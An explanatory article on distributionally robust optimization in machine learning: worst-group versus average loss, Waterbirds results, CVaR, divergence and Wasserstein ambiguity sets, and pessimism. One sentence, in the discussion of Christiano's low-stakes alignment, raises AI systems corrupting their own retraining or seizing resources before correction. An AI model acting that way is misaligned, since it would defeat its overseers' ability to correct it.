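# Trading average performance for reliability on the weakest inputs in AI training

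## Average loss, worst-region loss and why one might prefer the second

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of training a machine-learning model to perform better on the inputs it handles worst, whereas the usual methods optimize its average performance.

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. A loss function measures the fit: it assigns each prediction a number, zero when the prediction is exactly right and larger the further off it is. The standard procedure picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training examples. Statisticians call it empirical risk minimization (ERM), and since nearly everyone does it, "ordinary training" is a fair name. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $\ell$ for the loss and $(x_i, y_i)$ for an input and its correct answer, ordinary training on $n$ examples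 solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

An average weights each region of the input space (any part where performance can be measured separately) by its share of the examples. If a region holds 1% of the examples, a model can fail on all of them and lose only one percentage point of average accuracy.

A standard test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, which are regions defined in advance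 by labels on the data. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 (about 1.2%) show waterbirds on land, while 3,498 (73%) show landbirds on land, according to *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of methods for this kind of problem.

A model that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of these images, and one that misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land and nothing else would score 98.8%. Ordinary training gives a similar pattern, with 97.3% average accuracy on new images and 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. To measure accuracy on the rare groups, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds in the test set, because a test set as skewed as the training set would have held too few waterbirds on land for a reliable figure. They then calculated the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training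 set.

### The worst-case objective

DRO changes the quantity that training minimizes. In place of the one distribution that the data came from, the trainer names a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might face, the ambiguity set, and judges each model by its expected loss under the worst of them. With $L(\theta, Q)$ for the expected loss of the model $\theta$ on examples drawn from $Q$, DRO solves

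$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; L(\theta, Q).$$

One can read this as a game in two moves. The trainer chooses $\theta$, then an opponent sees $\theta$ and chooses the $Q$ that makes the loss largest (the "sup" can be treated as a maximum here). Knowing this, the trainer looks for the $\theta$ that makes this largest loss as small as possible. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the opponent has no choice, and the formula reduces to ordinary training.

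Where the groups are known, an obvious set is all their mixtures: the same four kinds of Waterbirds image, say, in any proportions whatever. This version is group DRO. There are infinitely many mixtures, which sounds like trouble, but the worst one is always a single group. Suppose a given model has expected losses $L_1, \dots, L_m$ on the $m$ groups. A mixture that puts weight $q_g$ on group $g$ has expected loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. Since the weights are non-negative and sum to one, this is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest thing in it. Putting all the weight on the group with the largest loss reaches that ceiling. So

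$$\sup_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g = \max_g L_g,$$

and the trainer only has to watch $m$ numbers. Sagawa and colleagues put it geometrically: the loss is linear in the weights, and a linear function over the set of all mixtures peaks at a corner. (Groups can tie, in which case mixtures of the tied groups are equally bad.) The argument needs every mixture to be in the set. If the trainer ruled out any mixture with more than half its weight on one group, the opponent's best reply would be half the worst group and half the second worst.

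### Two groups and one number

A model with a single parameter is enough to show the conflict. It predicts the same constant $t$ for every input, and its loss is the squared distance from the correct answer. The correct answer is 0 for group A, which makes up 90% of the data, and 1 for group B, the other 10%. The loss is therefore $t^2$ on A and $(1-t)^2$ on B.

Ordinary training minimizes $0.9\,t^2 + 0.1\,(1-t)^2$. Setting the derivative, $1.8\,t - 0.2\,(1-t)$, to zero gives $t = 0.1$. Group DRO minimizes the larger of A's loss, $t^2$, and B's loss, $(1-t)^2$. When $t$ is below 0.5, B's loss is larger and falls as $t$ rises. When $t$ is above 0.5, A's loss is larger and rises with $t$. The larger loss is therefore smallest where the two are equal, at $t = 0.5$.

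| Prediction | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0.1$ (ordinary training) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| $t = 0.3$ | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| $t = 0.5$ (group DRO) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

"Worst mixture" can mean two things here. It can mean the mixture that gives a fixed model its highest loss, which is all B for a model fixed at $t = 0.1$. It can also mean the mixture that leaves the highest loss even when the model is trained for it, which is half A and half B. If B's share is $\beta$, ordinary training gives $t = \beta$ and an average loss of $\beta(1-\beta)$. This loss is largest at $\beta = 0.5$ and is zero when the data are all B, because the model then predicts 1. In this example, group DRO therefore gives the same answer as ordinary training on data that are half A and half B.

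The example also guarantees a trade-off by making the model predict the same constant for two groups whose best constants differ. If the model had any input that revealed the group, it could predict 0 for A and 1 for B, with no loss on either group and therefore no trade-off.

### Reasons for wanting the second solution

The mix of inputs may change through subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of groups differ between training and deployment but the content of each group stays the same. Yang and colleagues write the training distribution as $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ and the deployment distribution as $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, where nobody has observed the weights $\beta_g$ in advance. In the two-group example, the prediction $t = 0.1$ has an average loss of $0.01 + 0.80\,\beta$ when B's share is $\beta$. That is 0.09 at the training share of 10%, 0.25 at 30% and 0.49 at 60%. The prediction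 $t = 0.5$ has an average loss of 0.25 at every share. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives the general result that the change in loss is zero if the group losses are equal, and otherwise depends on how far the proportions move, how far apart the group losses are, and whether the high-loss groups gain share.

The worst-group solution therefore has an average loss 0.16 higher if the group shares stay the same, and a lower average loss only if B's share passes 30%. Choosing between the two solutions depends on how likely that is, and often nobody knows. As Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, methods that adapt a model to a new population need data from that population, or at least a fixed idea of what it will be, and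 usually neither exists before deployment. The worst-group solution also doesn't protect against every kind of shift. One of the four basic shifts that Yang and colleagues distinguish is the arrival of inputs with an attribute that was absent from training, and no reweighting of the old groups includes such inputs.

Fairness is a reason to prefer worst-region loss even when the data do not change, because the groups may be people, who may be owed comparable service. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) open *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* with the example of a speech recognizer that has high overall accuracy but poor accuracy on minority accents. They treat accuracy as a resource to share out and apply John Rawls's difference principle, under which the fair arrangement is the one that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. This is the DRO objective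 applied to groups of people, and it does not require equality. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes Rawlsian fairness as raising the outcome of the worst-performing group but then formalizes it as minimizing the variance of the groups' outcomes. That is a different goal, since a model that performs equally badly for every group has zero variance.

Hashimoto and colleagues add an argument that does not depend on accepting Rawls. Users who get bad service leave, so the next round of training has fewer of them to learn from. In their simulation, two groups of 1,000 users start with similar, high accuracy. One group loses a few users by chance, retraining tilts the model slightly towards the other group, more users leave, and after 500 rounds the first group has almost vanished from the data. They also analyse a variant of the example above, with two equal groups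 whose correct answers are −1 and 1. Predicting 0 gives both groups the same loss. But if the share of users who stay falls exponentially as their loss rises, that equilibrium is unstable, and the only others are predicting −1 or predicting 1, each of which is exactly right for one group and badly wrong for the other.

Some failures are so bad that good performance elsewhere cannot make up for them. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his formal model, an agent acts through a series of episodes, each of which earns a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle (a human reviewer, for weak systems) can inspect the record of any episode, real or invented, and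 judge whether it was catastrophic. The agent can learn from these judgments during training but cannot consult the oracle while acting. Christiano scores a learning algorithm by its probability of a catastrophic failure and its total reward if there is none, without specifying how to trade one off against the other.

Giving catastrophes an enormous loss would be enough if training minimized the true average loss, but it minimizes the average over a sample. If a failure occurs once in a million decisions, a sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the enormous loss has no effect on training. A system that makes a million decisions a day will still fail about once a day. This is why Christiano thought that ordinary machine learning had no reliable way to avoid catastrophes without strong statistical assumptions.

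Group DRO only partly meets this demand. It minimizes the worst loss across groups, but each group's loss is still an average, so a model with a low worst-group loss can still fail disastrously on one of the 56 waterbirds. Ruling out single failures requires a search over individual inputs, and Christiano proposed using an adversary during training to find inputs that make the model fail. He also had to assume that some policy never leads to catastrophe, whatever the environment does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he later founded, has a plan with a less strict target. It would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using a method that holds up under adversarial pressure, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

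### The case for the average

Average loss is often the right objective. In the example, moving from $t = 0.1$ to $t = 0.5$ multiplies the loss by 25 for nine people in ten and cuts it by about two thirds for the tenth. Someone who knew the group sizes but not their own group, and cared only about their expected loss, would choose $t = 0.1$. *ProME* (2026), which presents a method for data without group labels, holds that performance on the weakest group determines whether a deployed predictor is usable. That is plausible for a medical screening tool but much less so for a film recommender.

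Christiano himself made the most careful argument for this side in a later essay, *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and so care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Nobody then needs to foresee a shift in the inputs. When one happens, the system does badly until it is retrained on the new inputs, and the total damage in the meantime is small. Formally, he aims for a total utility within $O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$ of an ideal system's over $T$ decisions, where $\rho$ bounds the harm that one decision can do and $k$ is the number of decisions made between gathering data and deploying a model trained on them. Because the shortfall grows only with the square root of $T$, the shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. There is a proof for convex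 losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), and Christiano offers a heuristic argument for neural networks.

The argument fails if AI systems can corrupt their own retraining, or seize resources, before anyone corrects them, and Christiano excludes such cases by definition. It is also in tension with the simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, in which retraining on fresh data drives the minority out. Retraining keeps the model in line with changes in the world as long as the mix of inputs does not depend on how well the model performs. If it does, the data come more and more from the people whom the model already suits.

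Duchi and Namkoong, who favour the robust approach, report that it gives up some average performance, can need more data to reach a given precision, and is not guaranteed to beat ordinary training when the actual shift is not the worst one in the set. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and found that better worst-group accuracy can come with worse results on other important measures, such as worst-case precision (the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, for the class where that share is lowest).

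### From Wald to robust optimization

Choosing by the worst case is older than machine learning. In 1939 Abraham Wald published a paper that treated estimation and hypothesis testing as instances of one problem, choosing a rule for acting on data. MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald* credits the paper with defining loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules. A minimax rule makes the greatest expected loss as small as possible; the equivalent for gains is called Wald's maximin. MacTutor also records a dispute over how much Wald owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper. Wald's paper already included the idea of a least favourable prior distribution, which in the two-group example is the even mixture.

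*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a long survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), follows the idea from there through operations research. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand and chooses how much to stock by preparing for the worst distribution that fits them. In 1973 Allen Soyster dropped probabilities and looked for the decision whose worst loss over a set of possible values is smallest. This approach became robust optimization, but few others took it up until the late 1990s. It treats every value in the set alike, however improbable, so its answers can be too cautious to use. Researchers returned to sets of distributions for that reason.

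The survey also connects DRO with ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even when the second might offer better odds. This preference explains some of the appeal of worst-case reasoning, though it isn't necessarily wise. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so Scarf's kind of set includes some that ample data would rule out. From 2013 on, researchers instead built the set around the observed data, with a radius they could tune.

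## Ambiguity sets: choosing which worst cases count

An ambiguity set that contains every distribution over the training examples lets the opponent put all the weight on the single worst example. The sets in use lie between this extreme and ordinary training, and they differ a good deal in which distributions they include.

Ten examples are enough to compare most of these ambiguity sets. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on eight examples, 1.0 on the ninth and 3.0 on the tenth, for an average of 0.48. Group 1 contains the 1.0 and five of the 0.1s, and its average loss is 0.25. Group 2 contains the 3.0 and the other three 0.1s, and its average loss is 0.825. We keep the model fixed and calculate its worst-case loss under each set. Training would then adjust the model to reduce that loss.

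A distribution $Q$ over the $n$ training examples can be written as a list of weights. Let $w_i$ be the probability of example $i$ under $Q$ divided by its probability in the training data, $1/n$. The weights are non-negative and average 1, and the expected loss under $Q$ is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. A set of such distributions therefore determines which weights the opponent may use.

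### Mixtures of known groups

With $P_g$ for the distribution of group $g$, the set behind group DRO is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_g q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g q_g = 1 \Big\}.$$

Here, all members of a group must share one weight. In the example, the opponent gives a weight of 2.5 to each of the four members of group 2 and zero to everything else, for a worst case of 0.825. It cannot give the member with a loss of 3.0 more weight than the three easy members of the same group.

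This set covers subpopulation shifts of any size, but no changes within a group. It also requires a group label on every training example.

### A cap on each weight: CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. It needs no group labels. As an ambiguity set, it lets the opponent choose any weights up to $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 20\%$ the cap is 5, and the opponent puts all the weight on the two hardest of the ten examples, for a worst-case loss of 2.0. At 40% the cap is 2.5, so the opponent must also put weight on two of the examples with a loss of 0.1, and the worst-case loss falls to 1.05.

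Searching over all permitted weights would be slow, but there is a shortcut. Take any number $\eta$, and write $(x)_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. Because the weights average 1,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i \ell_i \;=\; \eta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i(\ell_i - \eta) \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+ .$$

The inequality drops the negative terms and replaces each remaining weight by its cap. It holds for every $\eta$, so the worst case cannot exceed the smallest value that the right-hand side takes. The opponent can also reach that value, by setting the weight to $1/\alpha$ for losses above a threshold, to zero for losses below it, and sharing what is left among losses equal to it. Hence

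$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

This formula, called the dual form, replaces a search over distributions with a search for one number, the threshold, which a trainer can adjust together with the model's parameters. At 40%, the best threshold is 0.1 and the average excess over it is 0.38, so the formula gives $0.1 + 2.5 \times 0.38 = 1.05$, as before.

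The cap also determines which groups CVaR protects. Suppose the deployment data consist only of a group that makes up a share $p$ of the original data. Each member then has weight $1/p$ and everything else has weight zero, which the cap permits exactly when $p \ge \alpha$. So $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is at least as large as the average loss of every group whose share is $\alpha$ or more, even if no one has labelled or thought of that group. The bound can fail for smaller groups. For instance, the example with loss 3.0 is by itself a group with a 10% share, and its loss is above the 2.0 that CVaR gives at 20%. To cover the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, $\alpha$ could be no larger than about 1.2%.

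The bound is often loose. At 40%, CVaR exceeds the loss of group 2 because the opponent can also pick the loss of 1.0 from group 1, and the examples it picks need not resemble any real group. But the bound can be tight, as in the earlier two-group example, where every member of a group has the same loss. There, CVaR at 10% equals the worst-group loss for every prediction $t$, and minimizing it gives $t = 0.5$ without any group labels. Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar result for populations whose values are normally distributed around different centres. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, the CVaR solution approaches the one a trainer who knew the groups would choose.

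If the trainer computes CVaR on the training sample, the bound covers only the groups' training losses, and their losses on new data may be higher. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) address this gap in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*. They give a convex procedure for controlling the loss of the worst subpopulation of a given size and prove how fast its guarantee tightens as the amount of data grows.

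### A budget for all the weights: divergence balls

Instead of capping each weight, one can limit how far the weights stray from 1 overall. An f-divergence measures this with a convex function $f$ that is zero at 1:

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[ f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right) \right], \qquad \text{which on a sample is } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(w_i).$$

The ambiguity set is the ball $\{Q : D_f(Q\,\|\,P) \le \rho\}$ with radius $\rho$. The two most common choices of $f$ are $f(w) = w\log w - w + 1$, which gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, which gives the chi-square divergence. Kuhn and colleagues leave out the one half in the chi-square divergence, so a radius of 0.1 here is 0.2 in their survey. Either ball describes a limited change in the mix of inputs, in a direction not known in advance. The opponent may raise many weights slightly or a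 few weights a lot, as long as the divergence is at most $\rho$.

For a small chi-square ball the worst case has a simple formula. The opponent gets the most for its budget by making the weights rise in a straight line with the loss, which gives

$$\text{worst case} = \text{mean} + \sqrt{2\rho}\;\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses. In the example $\sigma$ is about 0.88, so a radius of 0.1 gives $0.48 + 0.447 \times 0.88$, or about 0.87. The 3.0 gets a weight of 2.28, the 1.0 gets 1.26 and each 0.1 gets 0.81.

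The formula breaks down once it would make a weight negative, which happens here at a radius of about 2.7. Duchi and Namkoong give a dual form that works at any radius:

$$\min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+2\rho}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2} \Big\}.$$

The reasoning is the same as for CVaR up to the last step. There is no cap to substitute for the weights, but the budget limits their mean square to $1 + 2\rho$, so the last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares) instead. Losses above the threshold now count by their squares, so the largest count most. At radius 0.1 the best threshold is about −1.49, which is below every loss, so no example drops out. When the radius exceeds 2.7, the threshold rises above 0.1 and the eight easy examples stop counting.

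For KL, the worst-case weights grow exponentially with the loss. Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, use this to train neural networks by drawing each example with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \ell_i}$. Their $\beta$ comes from penalizing the divergence instead of fixing a radius. In the ten-loss example, $\beta \approx 0.4$ corresponds to a KL radius of 0.1 and gives a worst case of 0.93, which is higher than the chi-square value because KL penalizes large weights less. KL is also more fragile when losses have no upper limit because, as Duchi and Namkoong point out, its worst case is finite only if the average of an exponential of the loss is finite. The chi-square version needs only a finite mean square, and CVaR needs only a finite mean.

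| Ambiguity set | Weight on the 1.0 | Weight on the 3.0 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Mixtures of groups 1 and 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.825 |
| Chi-square ball, radius 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.87 |
| KL ball, radius 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.93 |
| CVaR at 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| CVaR at 20% | 5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Every distribution on the ten examples | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |

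None of these sets contains a distribution that gives probability to inputs missing from the training data. For KL and chi-square, if $Q$ gives positive probability to an input that has probability zero in the data, the ratio $dQ/dP$ is infinite, and because $f$ grows faster than linearly, the divergence is infinite too. For some other divergences, $f$ grows only linearly. Total variation, with $f(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}|w-1|$, stays finite when $Q$ gives probability to new inputs, so its ball can contain such distributions. Kuhn and colleagues describe a "restricted" version that excludes them by definition, and much of the literature uses it.

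Whether this matters is debatable. In *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis on how large models learn, Zhai (2025) argues that changes of weight are the only kind of shift that needs study for such models, because their training data are so extensive that they probably include any given test example, and because people usually fine-tune a model before using it in a new domain. This is fairly convincing for common kinds of input, but less so for a group with 56 training images, which leave out most of what the group can look like.

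### Moving the examples: Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another, as if each were a heap of earth. Let $c(z, z')$ be the cost of moving a unit of probability from the example $z$ to the example $z'$, typically the distance between them. A transport plan $\gamma$ says how much goes from where to where, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

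$$W_1(P, Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[c(z,z')\big].$$

The ambiguity set is the ball of all $Q$ within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution. Changing every image in a dataset imperceptibly gives a tiny Wasserstein distance but an infinite KL divergence, because no altered image coincides with an original. The Wasserstein ball therefore describes small changes to the inputs themselves, such as those from a slightly different camera, measurement noise or deliberate tampering.

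A Wasserstein worst case depends on how the loss changes around each example, so the ten losses alone don't determine it. Suppose the loss changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. A ball of radius 0.1 then allows an average movement of up to 0.1, which can raise the expected loss by at most 0.2, from 0.48 to 0.68. The opponent could use all of this movement on one example, moving it by a whole unit and leaving the other nine where they are. A variant, the infinite-order distance $W_\infty$, rules this out by limiting the largest movement instead of the average.

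A Wasserstein ball also permits reweighting, but the farther probability has to move, the less of it can be moved. Shifting weight from a picture of a landbird to one of a waterbird moves probability across the distance between the two pictures, so a small ball allows little of that shift. The two families of set therefore protect against different changes in the data, and a small Wasserstein ball around the whole dataset may give a rare group no protection.

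The computation is harder too. For simple models there are exact dual forms, but Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, know of no tractable one for neural networks. Like others before them, they replace the fixed radius with a price $\gamma$ per unit of distance (here a number, not a plan), which gives

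$$\sup_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \gamma\, W_1(Q, \hat P) \big\} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \hat P}\Big[ \sup_{z'} \big\{ \ell(z') - \gamma\, c(z, z') \big\} \Big],$$

where $\hat P$ is the training distribution. On the right, each example has its own small problem: move wherever the gain in loss most exceeds the cost of getting there. A computer can approximate the answer by nudging the example uphill on the loss, which is also how adversarial training alters its inputs.

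Because these balls are defined by distance, they are also sensitive to bad data. If 1% of a dataset's entries are corrupt and lie 1,000 units from where they belong, the true distribution is about 10 units from the observed one, and any ball of sensible size around the observed data excludes it. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) addresses this with a distance that first discards the small fraction of probability that would have to move farthest.

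### Setting the radius

For CVaR, $\alpha$ is simply the smallest share of the data that deserves protection. The radius of a divergence ball is harder to interpret. A chi-square ball contains the shift to a single group with share $p$ if its radius is at least $(1-p)/2p$. This minimum is 0.75 for group 2 in the example and about 42 for waterbirds on land. Such a ball also contains many shifts the trainer did not intend to cover. At radius 0.75, the chi-square worst case in the example is 1.56, against 1.05 for CVaR at 40%, although both sets cover every group with a 40% share. Covering too much leads to pessimism, which means giving up performance to guard against distributions that will not occur.

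Duchi and Namkoong regard the choice of divergence and radius as an open problem, but offer two rules of thumb. The first is to sort the training data by the value to be predicted, divide them into five equal parts and hold back a fifth of each. The trainer fits models with various radii to the rest and keeps the one with the lowest loss on its worst held-back part. The second is to tune the radius on a small extra dataset, if one is available, from a population on which models do worse than average. In their simulations, the second rule worked well even for rare groups quite unlike the one that supplied the extra data. Both rules use differences within the available data as a proxy for differences between those data and future data, and the two kinds of difference may not be similar.

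Another of their simulations shows why no radius suits every case. They trained linear classifiers on 100 examples, then gradually rotated the true boundary between the two classes. With no rotation, ordinary training had the lowest average loss. Under a large rotation, the order reversed, and the model trained against the widest set did best.

There is also an older, purely statistical way to set the radius, which is to shrink it in proportion to $1/n$ as the sample grows. Substituting $\rho/n$ for $\rho$ in the chi-square formula gives

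$$\text{mean} + \sqrt{2\rho}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Since $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is the standard error of the mean, this is an ordinary upper confidence limit for the average loss. Kuhn and colleagues report a sharper result for a set related to the KL ball, consisting of the distributions under which the observed data are likely enough. If the radius of this set shrinks as $1/n$, its worst case is asymptotically the least conservative confidence limit of its kind. Both results answer a different question, which is how far the sample's average loss might be from the average loss in the same, unchanged population.

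In the example, setting $\rho = 1$ gives a radius of 0.1 for ten examples. If the sample grows to 1,000 with the losses in the same proportions, the radius falls to 0.001, the worst case is 0.52, and the hardest tenth of the examples count only 13% more than in ordinary training. At 100,000 examples, the worst case is 0.484 and the extra weight is 1.3%. A modest real shift, in which a group's share doubles from 10% to 20%, has a chi-square divergence of 0.056 at any sample size, so it falls outside the shrinking ball once there are more than 18 examples.

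The remaining effect is a mild penalty on models whose losses vary widely, and it fades as data accumulate. This is a form of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting accidents of its sample. It can be useful, but it doesn't protect against a change in the population. That protection requires keeping the radius fixed, which means the worst case won't converge to the average as data accumulate.

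### Uncertainty within the groups

Group DRO treats each group's distribution as known. This is reasonable for a group with thousands of examples but not for one with 56, so three recent designs put a Wasserstein ball around each group to account for the uncertainty.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, use the set

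$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_g q_g Q_g \;:\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \varepsilon_g \text{ for every } g \Big\}, \qquad \varepsilon_g = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and the $q_g$ are any group proportions. The opponent chooses the mixture and also moves the examples inside each group. Small groups get larger balls: in Waterbirds, the radius for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land. The distances are not between pixels. The method measures them between the network's internal representations of the images, just before its final layer, on the view that nearby representations mean similar content. It never moves an example to a different label. In each training step the method picks a group and an example, pushes the representation a short way in the direction that raises the loss, increases the group's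 weight according to the result, and updates the model.

To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the contents of the rarest group between training and testing. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, during training and all seabirds, such as gulls, in the test. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits used here for recognizing blond hair, the rarest group is blond men. None of them wore glasses in training, and all of them did in the test. In CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, the researchers rotated the rarest group's test images by 90 degrees. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

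| Dataset | Group DRO, original test | Hierarchical set, original test | Group DRO, changed group | Hierarchical set, changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |
| CMNIST | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |

The extra uncertainty makes almost no difference on the original tests. It helps on the changed ones, most of all on CelebA, where group DRO loses about 30 points when glasses are introduced and the hierarchical set recovers about 12 of them. Its average accuracy there is about one point lower, 91.3% against 92.4%. The CelebA result rests on few photographs because the collection has few blond men with glasses.

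In the Waterbirds row, both methods do better on the supposedly harder test. Jo and colleagues trace this to three landbird species labeled "waterbird" in the original dataset. With the labels corrected, group DRO scores 94.1% on the original test and the hierarchical set scores 95.1%, so the change of species lowers each score by a point or two.

They choose $\varepsilon$ by a version of Duchi and Namkoong's first rule. They arrange each group's examples along a line by similarity, hold out the top fifth and the bottom fifth in turn, and keep the value that gives the best accuracy on the rarest group. For waterbirds, the two ends of the line were long-beaked and short-beaked birds. This ball has the same limitation as the shrinking divergence ball because $\varepsilon_g$ shrinks as a group grows. It allows for having seen too few members of a group, but would help little if a large, well-sampled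 group changed.

Konti and colleagues put a $W_1$ ball around each group and use the price $\gamma$ to limit movement. They tested the method on Adult, a dataset of about 48,000 people in which the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Race and income define six groups, two of which make up about 1% of the data each. The training data had equal numbers at every level of education, and the test data had the natural mix. Over ten runs, the worst-group accuracies were:

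| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average over the six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8% | 55% |
| Wasserstein DRO without groups | 3% | 52% |
| Group DRO | 56% | 70% |
| Wasserstein ball around each group | 61% | 71% |

The second row supports the point about distance. A ball around the data as a whole did not help the small groups, and it left accuracy on the worst one slightly below that of ordinary training. Most of the improvement comes from using the groups. Adding the balls raises worst-group accuracy by five points, which is about as much as the results varied from run to run (the standard deviation was six points for the new method and four for group DRO). The gap widened when the researchers varied the mix of education in the test data. The new method's worst-group accuracy was then 60–63%, compared with 40–45% for group DRO.

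It is less clear that the Wasserstein ball is responsible for the good results. The best value of the distance penalty $\gamma$ was 0.0001, the lowest that Konti and colleagues tried, which barely penalizes distance at all. The altered examples presumably stayed near the originals because the search stops after 100 small steps. They report similar results for values of $\gamma$ up to 10, and consider it an advantage that $\gamma$ needs little tuning. But this also means that little can be inferred from $\gamma$ about which shifts the model can withstand.

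Jung, Lee and colleagues use an algorithm to choose the radii in *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes*. Their ambiguity set has a Wasserstein ball within each group and a divergence ball around the group proportions, so the opponent can shift all the weight to a tiny group only if the divergence ball's radius allows it. An outer procedure adjusts all the radii while an inner one trains the model against the resulting set. The outer procedure works without derivatives, using a quickly computed approximation of how the outcome depends on the radii to decide which to try next. Each group's radius can therefore reflect how much that group is likely to change, for instance after a new policy that affects only some of the groups, whereas the rule $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ depends only on group size.

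## Pessimism: the cost of guarding against the wrong worst case

Pessimism means giving up performance on plausible inputs to guard against distributions that will not occur, or on which no model could do better. It is easy to confuse with a real conflict between regions, because both lower average performance. In the earlier two-group example, where the correct answer is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, moving the prediction from 0.1 to 0.5 hurts A and lowers average performance, but it helps B. This is a real conflict rather than pessimism, because both groups exist and no constant prediction suits both.

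Now suppose the trainer adds a third group, C, whose correct answer is 3, but C never turns up in practice. The worst-group prediction becomes 1.5, halfway between A's answer and C's. A's loss rises from 0.25 to 2.25 and B's stays at 0.25, so the change helps neither group. If another model does at least as well on every group that matters, and better on one of them, a conflict between those groups can't explain why the first model does worse.

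The test is hard to apply in advance, since one rarely knows which distributions will occur. Decision theorists face the same difficulty. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) points out that DRO has the same form as max-min expected utility, a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler derived in 1989 from axioms about preferences. In that rule, the size of the set of distributions reflects both how little the decision-maker knows and how much they dislike not knowing, so the set alone does not show which of the two may have made a model very cautious. A softer rule, variational preferences, replaces the set's boundary with a penalty that grows as a distribution becomes less plausible, but someone still has to choose the penalty.

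### Sets that are too flexible

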